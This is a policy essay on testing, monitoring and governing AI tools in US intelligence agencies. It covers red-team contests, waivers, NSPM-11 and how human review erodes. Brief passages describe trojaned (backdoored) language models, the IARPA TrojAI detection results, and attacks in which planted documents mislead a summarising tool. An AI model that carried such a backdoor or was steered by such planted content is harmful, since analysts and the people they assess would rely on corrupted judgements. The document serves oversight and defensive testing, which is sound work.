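The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Pentagon's current benchmarking pilots as vendor-led and calls for red-teaming before deployment and benchmarking throughout a model's life. Suppliers' staff can be frank about their own products in research papers, as Google DeepMind researchers were when they helped break Model Armor, Google's filter. A sales team deciding what to show a customer has less reason to publish such a result.

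Outsiders are most useful for the variety of attacks they try, and they can test summarising tools without access to secrets. An agency could build an unclassified copy of its tool with public documents and an invented shipping firm, then offer prizes for misleading it. It could run the contest on several commercial models to avoid revealing which one it uses. Cleared staff would then try the winning attacks on the real system. Some would probably work, since some attack strategies in the 2026 competition carried over to 21 of its 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

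It is harder to let outsiders test a detector of foreign spies, because even a copy would reveal what the agency looks for. An in-house team is the realistic choice, and it should include people who have run human agents. The team should have access to the full model, since an adversary may have stolen it, and should report to someone who did not buy the tool. A cleared oversight body should receive the complete results, including the number of attempts and what the team knew about the tool, so that it can judge how thorough the testing was if the team reports no weaknesses.

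### Published results from government tests

The most detailed public results come from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme looked for trojans, hidden flaws that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears, such as the front company's name in the earlier example of poisoned training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams built programs to detect the trojans, and the testers ran them on models withheld from the teams, using computers without internet access.

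False positives were a major problem in trojan detection, partly because a badly trained model can behave like a sabotaged one. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and nobody could be sure a model was clean after removing a trojan. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated AI red team or certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems.

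In one experiment on language models, a simple test of a model's internal activity detected when a trojan was active, with an average score of 0.935, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers built the test from examples containing the trigger. An agency that suspects a trojan usually does not know the trigger, so it could not build the same test.

The Pentagon has published a result from a test of language models outside intelligence work. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models for summarising medical notes and giving medical advice, according to Fox in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. The technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", Defense One reported in *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*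 (2025). The findings are a useful list of things to fix, but an error rate can't be calculated from them without the number of attempts.

Neither exercise tested a tool that intelligence analysts use. The figures for SKYNET became public through a leak, those for Lavender through anonymous interviews, and those for the Air Force's target-recognition program through an official's remarks; none came from published test reports.

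### A new model within ten days

These results apply only to the version tested. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, said in a Federal News Network webinar that the agency can in some cases offer new models to users within seven to 10 days of their release, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*. MeriTalk does not mention which tests a model must pass in that time. ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026) reports that Soong has also described a shift from years of deliberation to rapid experiments, and adds that trust, governance and cost limit the pace.

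In a January memo, the Pentagon, now the Department of War, called for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The memo also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". In May, eight AI companies agreed to deploy their products on the department's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). With more suppliers, the department will probably have more new versions to test.

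Soong's figure is the delay before a model becomes available, and he did not say how often the CIA replaces one. But frequent replacement would leave little time to gather evidence about each version. Suppose testers plant 10 cases a week and the system catches them all:

| Time before replacement | Planted cases | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 14 | 19% |
| 30 days | 43 | 7% |
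| 90 days | 129 | 2.3% |
| One year | 521 | 0.6% |

Earlier test results keep some value when a model changes, since the new version may behave like the old one, but the agency has to test how similar the two are. It can run thousands of stored cases through both versions overnight and have analysts check only those where the answers differ. This finds new errors quickly but misses cases where both versions give the same wrong answer.

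Some testing can also happen before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has early access to models from five companies and has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The center evaluates models for national security risks, which is different from checking whether a model drops a source's caveats when it summarises an agency's reports.

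Human red-teaming and a trial run still take weeks. An agency could let staff use a new model for low-risk work after 10 days and keep the older one for assessments until the slower tests are complete. This would delay the new model's use only in assessments, where errors are hardest to notice.

### When to withdraw a system

Before it sees any test results, the agency should decide what result would lead it to withdraw a tool. By the time a bad result arrives, analysts may depend on the tool and managers may have defended it in public. The decision should belong to someone who did not choose the tool.

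Suppose an agency withdraws any detector that misses three or more of 60 planted cases in a month. A detector that misses 10% of such cases would fail in about 95% of months. A good one that misses 1% would fail in only 2% of months, but would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in a year. The agency could therefore respond to a first failure by restricting the detector and immediately planting another 60 cases, then withdraw it if it fails again.

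An agency should suspend a tool without any calculation if, for example, a planted web page changes the main conclusion of an assessment or the supplier alters the model without telling the agency.

The Department of War's memo instead makes usage and mission impact the main basis for deciding which AI tools to keep funding and which to retire. Officials could define mission impact to include the harm from errors, but usage cannot measure that harm. A tool that drops caveats from its summaries may be popular because that makes them easier to read.

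To withdraw the tool, the agency also needs a fallback, such as the previous version or analysts who can still do the work by hand. It then has to recheck the alerts and assessments that the tool influenced since its last successful test, which it can do only if it recorded which version was used for each one.

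## Rules that keep AI in an advisory role

An agency can decide in advance when it will withdraw a failing tool, but its managers can change their minds unless a rule binds them. Rules can help keep AI advisory in five ways. They can require a person to decide, require tests, require records, restrict the waivers that let officials skip a requirement, and give someone outside the agency the power to check. The main American rules on these points changed in June 2026, and four months later the government had still not published much of what was supposed to replace them.

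### Old rules withdrawn, new ones pending

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). It encouraged agencies to adopt AI but listed the risks, including automation bias and manipulation by foreign states. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules.

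The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. It labeled other uses "high-impact" and required extra safeguards for them. These uses included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when that could affect the person's liberty, job or entry to the country, and relying on AI alone to produce a finished intelligence analysis.

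President Trump withdrew NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. He replaced them with NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which aims to speed up AI adoption for reasons similar to Ratcliffe's.

NSPM-11 sets goals and leaves most of the detail to later documents. Officials had until 3 September to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to send standard testing methods to the White House. As of 7 October, the government appears to have published neither. Officials may still have met both deadlines, because NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the governance policy, and White House officials review the testing methods before any publication.

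The Committee on National Security Systems has to write the governance policy with the White House budget office. Trump ordered the committee re-established a week after he signed NSPM-11, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive requiring intelligence agencies to audit and register their AI, dates from three days before Trump took office. It rests on several other legal authorities, so it probably remains in force. But its use restrictions and minimum safeguards come from NSM-25 and the framework, and under NSPM-11 agencies are to update their guidance only after the new policy appears. In the meantime, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards an agency must apply to a high-impact tool. ODNI's 2024 interim guidance on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models)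 also recognises the framework's principles, according to DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*.

Requirements set by Congress are more secure because a president cannot cancel them by memorandum. The main ones are in the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, which Congress expanded in December 2025 through the annual intelligence authorisation law.

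| | Framework (withdrawn) | ODNI directive | Statute | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Human "consideration and/or oversight" | Staff answer for results and can reject output | No requirement | Agency heads answer for civil liberties |
| Testing | Realistic test before use, then monitoring | Continuous, or as often as the agency decides | Standards in proportion to risk | Required, with methods to follow |
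| Records | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | Registry of models | Documentation for auditors | Left to the coming policy |
| Waivers | One year, renewable, reported within three days | Reported within three days | No provision | Only for contracts with suppliers |
| Outside review | Mostly the agency's own officials | Mostly the agency's own staff | No provision | Reports to the White House |

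### Whether a person has to decide

None of the four requires a person to make every intelligence judgement. The framework asked for "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions based on AI. An agency could claim to provide oversight by having an official merely watch a system that made decisions by itself.

Under the framework, an agency could circulate a report written entirely by AI only if it warned readers that the report was based solely on AI output and applied the high-impact safeguards. Those rules were still in force in April 2026, when the CIA announced its first AI-generated report. If no officer had reviewed that report, the CIA should have labelled it and applied the safeguards.

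NSPM-11 uses the phrase "human oversight" only in a criticism of America's competitors. Its operative text requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system that automatically put people under surveillance could meet that definition if someone could review the results afterwards and stop it.

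NSPM-11 also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, so it is clear who is at fault if an agency uses AI for unlawful surveillance. It does not identify who answers for a particular assessment, and an assessment that badly misjudged a foreign leader's intentions would breach none of these duties. NSPM-11 also does not require anyone to explain an AI system's output.

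The ODNI directive comes closest to defining an advisory role. Under it, intelligence staff "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that draw on AI. But it does not require agencies to record which member of staff made each judgement. Without that record, an inspector may be able to hold only a whole team responsible, rather than a particular person.

Under a firmer rule, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officials may not rely solely on AI output for an arrest, a search, a seizure, a civil penalty or a denial of government benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. DHS revised the directive containing this rule in September 2026, and it covers the department's intelligence offices. Because the rule bars only sole reliance on AI, an official can comply by adding a second reason, however weak.

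The revision also narrowed the human oversight requirement. The earlier version required oversight whenever DHS used AI for a significant or final decision. The new version requires it only for high-impact uses, in which AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. An official who lists three reasons for a search could argue that the AI score was not a principal basis.

A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect the same month sets a more exact rule. It treats AI-written code as unverified input and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for intelligence analysis could bar AI-written claims from an assessment until a named analyst has checked each one against its source.

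### Tests and records

The 2024 framework required agencies to test a high-impact system in realistic conditions and to drop it if the test did not show that it worked. Agencies also had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, a comparison that would have helped with programmes such as Quiet Skies. Reviewers who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it where practicable.

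NSPM-11 keeps the duty to test and adds plans for a shared test range. It calls for systems to keep performing outside their intended operating conditions, which the Air Force's target-recognition program failed to do. But it does not require independent testers or specify what an agency must do when a system fails.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, makes the best case for this approach in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that because the government now depends on models it cannot build itself, it has to build its own means of checking them, including independent evaluation, so that speed and safeguards go together. Independent evaluation would be better than each agency inventing its own tests, but NSPM-11 does not promise it.

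The December 2025 law requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, and every agency head to track how well the agency's AI performs. However, it sets no deadline for the standards, and the director of national intelligence decides what level of performance should lead an agency to retrain or retire a model. The law's examples of common uses are machine translation and recognising objects in images, for which testers can usually establish the right answer. The law does not mention systems that look for spies or terrorists.

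The record-keeping rules also have gaps. The ODNI directive exempts free public AI tools from most of its requirements, including registration and audits, if staff use them unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could therefore ask a public chatbot to summarise foreign news without the tool appearing in the central registry. The Pentagon's software teams, by contrast, must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code.

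### Waivers and the dispute at Homeland Security

Almost any set of rules needs exceptions, since an agency may face an emergency before it has finished a test. Under the 2024 framework, a chief AI officer could waive safeguards but not the bans on certain uses. The officer could grant a waiver for up to a year and renew it, but had to give written reasons and notify the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Every year, the director of national intelligence had to publish the total number of waivers in the intelligence agencies.

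The revised DHS directive gives the department's chief AI officer much more freedom. The officer may waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, after consulting relevant officials and documenting the technical and operational reasons. A waiver may not conflict with law, regulation or government-wide policy.

DHS's updated AI policy kept a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or to predict people's future behaviour. In the same month, its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor one million people and identify potential crimes before they happen, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. If the contractor used software that wrongly flagged 1% of those people, about 10,000 would come under suspicion.

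ICE told FedScoop that it would check whether any AI the contractor used complied with the directive. The ICE spokesperson called the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI since a September 2026 order. In US documents from then on, the phrase can mean ordinary software.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects that the chief AI officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without independent review or notice to Congress or the public. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told FedScoop. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies.

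The strongest complaint is about the lack of notice and an expiry date, because the 2024 framework shows that an agency can have flexibility with both. The requirement to follow government-wide policy also limits intelligence work less than it appears to, because Trump withdrew that policy for national security systems in June and the public has not seen its replacement.

NSPM-11 has a waiver process too, but only for contracts. An agency wanting to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies can get an exception for up to a year, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The coming governance policy will presumably determine who can waive a test. Under NSPM-11, that policy should stay close, where appropriate, to the civilian rules in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*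 (2025). Those rules require risk management for high-impact uses, so the new policy may restore some of what the framework contained.

### Who checks from outside

The framework relied mainly on privacy and civil liberties officials who worked inside each agency and reported to its head or deputy head. The ODNI directive requires audits whose results the agency's own staff can review and verify. Inspectors general, courts and congressional committees keep their existing powers, but neither document gives them new ones for AI. Neither presidential memorandum creates rights that a person can enforce in court against the government, so the lorry driver could not sue the agency just because it had skipped a test that one of the memorandums required.

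In October 2026 the White House gave a new AI task force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton's office also writes the AI rules for the intelligence agencies, so the task force cannot replace an outside check on them.

Suppliers can also impose limits. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and to prevent suppliers from disabling a system or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval.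 Control over changes helps testers, but ending contracts over usage limits like Anthropic's would remove one of the few limits on intelligence AI that comes from outside the government.

EPIC, a US privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to rights. The group objects that the memorandum removed a framework of concrete steps and put nothing comparable in its place. It also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights also protect many noncitizens. The wording cannot take those rights away, but an official might rely on it when deciding whose records need careful handling.

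Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the nine-country aircraft experiment, sees more continuity than change between the two memorandums. Both affirm that humans should remain accountable, as experts from both parties have long wanted. He doubts, however, that people will trust this White House to do what it says, and he wants Congress to keep watching. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

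Horowitz is right that the principle of accountability has survived, but an inspector needs procedures to apply it, and most of the published ones disappeared with the framework. EPIC's criticism will remain persuasive unless the new governance policy restores those procedures and overseers can see the policy. One advantage of a law is that the next president could not rescind it with a signature.

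### National security exclusions in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems and bans some uses, such as predicting solely from profiling that a person will commit a crime. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act can apply when a police force uses an intelligence agency's detector for ordinary crime, but not to the agency's own use.

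The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions. People who think a member state has spied on them unlawfully can therefore complain to the European Court of Human Rights, but they cannot use the convention to demand a test of the software.

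Both exclusions leave the details to national law. Britain relies on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires agencies to get warrants for their most intrusive work, and on codes of practice that officials must take into account. These rules, and the GCHQ controls based on them, govern intrusion rather than error rates.

British law therefore provides strong outside review but does much less to make agencies test their AI. The withdrawn American framework set detailed requirements for testing but provided little outside review.

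### Losing the advisory role without breaking a rule

Suppose an agency requires an analyst's approval before anyone collects more data about a person flagged by an alert. If ten analysts review 160 alerts a day, each has 16 and can spend half an hour on every one, which is enough time to check the underlying records.

A manager then lowers the detector's threshold, and the number of alerts rises to 640 a day. The agency hires no more analysts, so each one has to clear 64 alerts in the same eight hours, or one every seven and a half minutes. If a real check takes half an hour, the analysts can check only a quarter of the alerts and have to approve or reject the rest at a glance, even though every decision still has a trained person's name on it.

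To clear the backlog, the agency changes the default so that collection goes ahead unless an analyst objects within a day. The analysts go back to reading 160 alerts properly, and the other 480 go through unread. If 5% of all alerts are real, about 456 harmless people a day come under closer scrutiny without anyone having looked at their files.

None of this clearly violates the American rules. The analysts can still reject any alert, as the ODNI directive requires. A manager can monitor the results and switch the system off, which satisfies NSPM-11's definition of controllability. Even under the 2024 framework, which directed agencies to develop processes to reduce overreliance on AI, a training course might have been enough, without any change to the quota.

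The agency's statistics could also make the arrangement look successful. Suppose the analysts correctly reject all 152 false alerts among the 160 they read. The log would then contain objections to 152 of 640 alerts, or 24%. A manager could cite a 76% agreement rate between analysts and the machine to justify cutting reviewers, even though 95% of the machine's alerts were false.

AI can also move beyond its advisory role when officials use its results for a new purpose. An agency might approve a detector only for deciding which files to read first. Later, an officer mentions a high score in a request for surveillance, the request succeeds, and colleagues begin to include scores in theirs. The scores are now being used as evidence against people, and nobody has tested the detector for that purpose.

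More specific rules could prevent much of this. An alert should lapse unless a person approves it. The agency should measure how long a proper check takes and limit each analyst's daily quota accordingly. It should treat a lower threshold, a much longer queue or a new use of the score as a new system that needs fresh approval. Reports on how often analysts agree with the machine should count only alerts that the analysts opened.

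Under these rules, the agency would miss about 24 real threats a day if the 480 unread alerts lapsed. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first could reduce that number. The agency would need 30 more analysts to check all 640 alerts properly.
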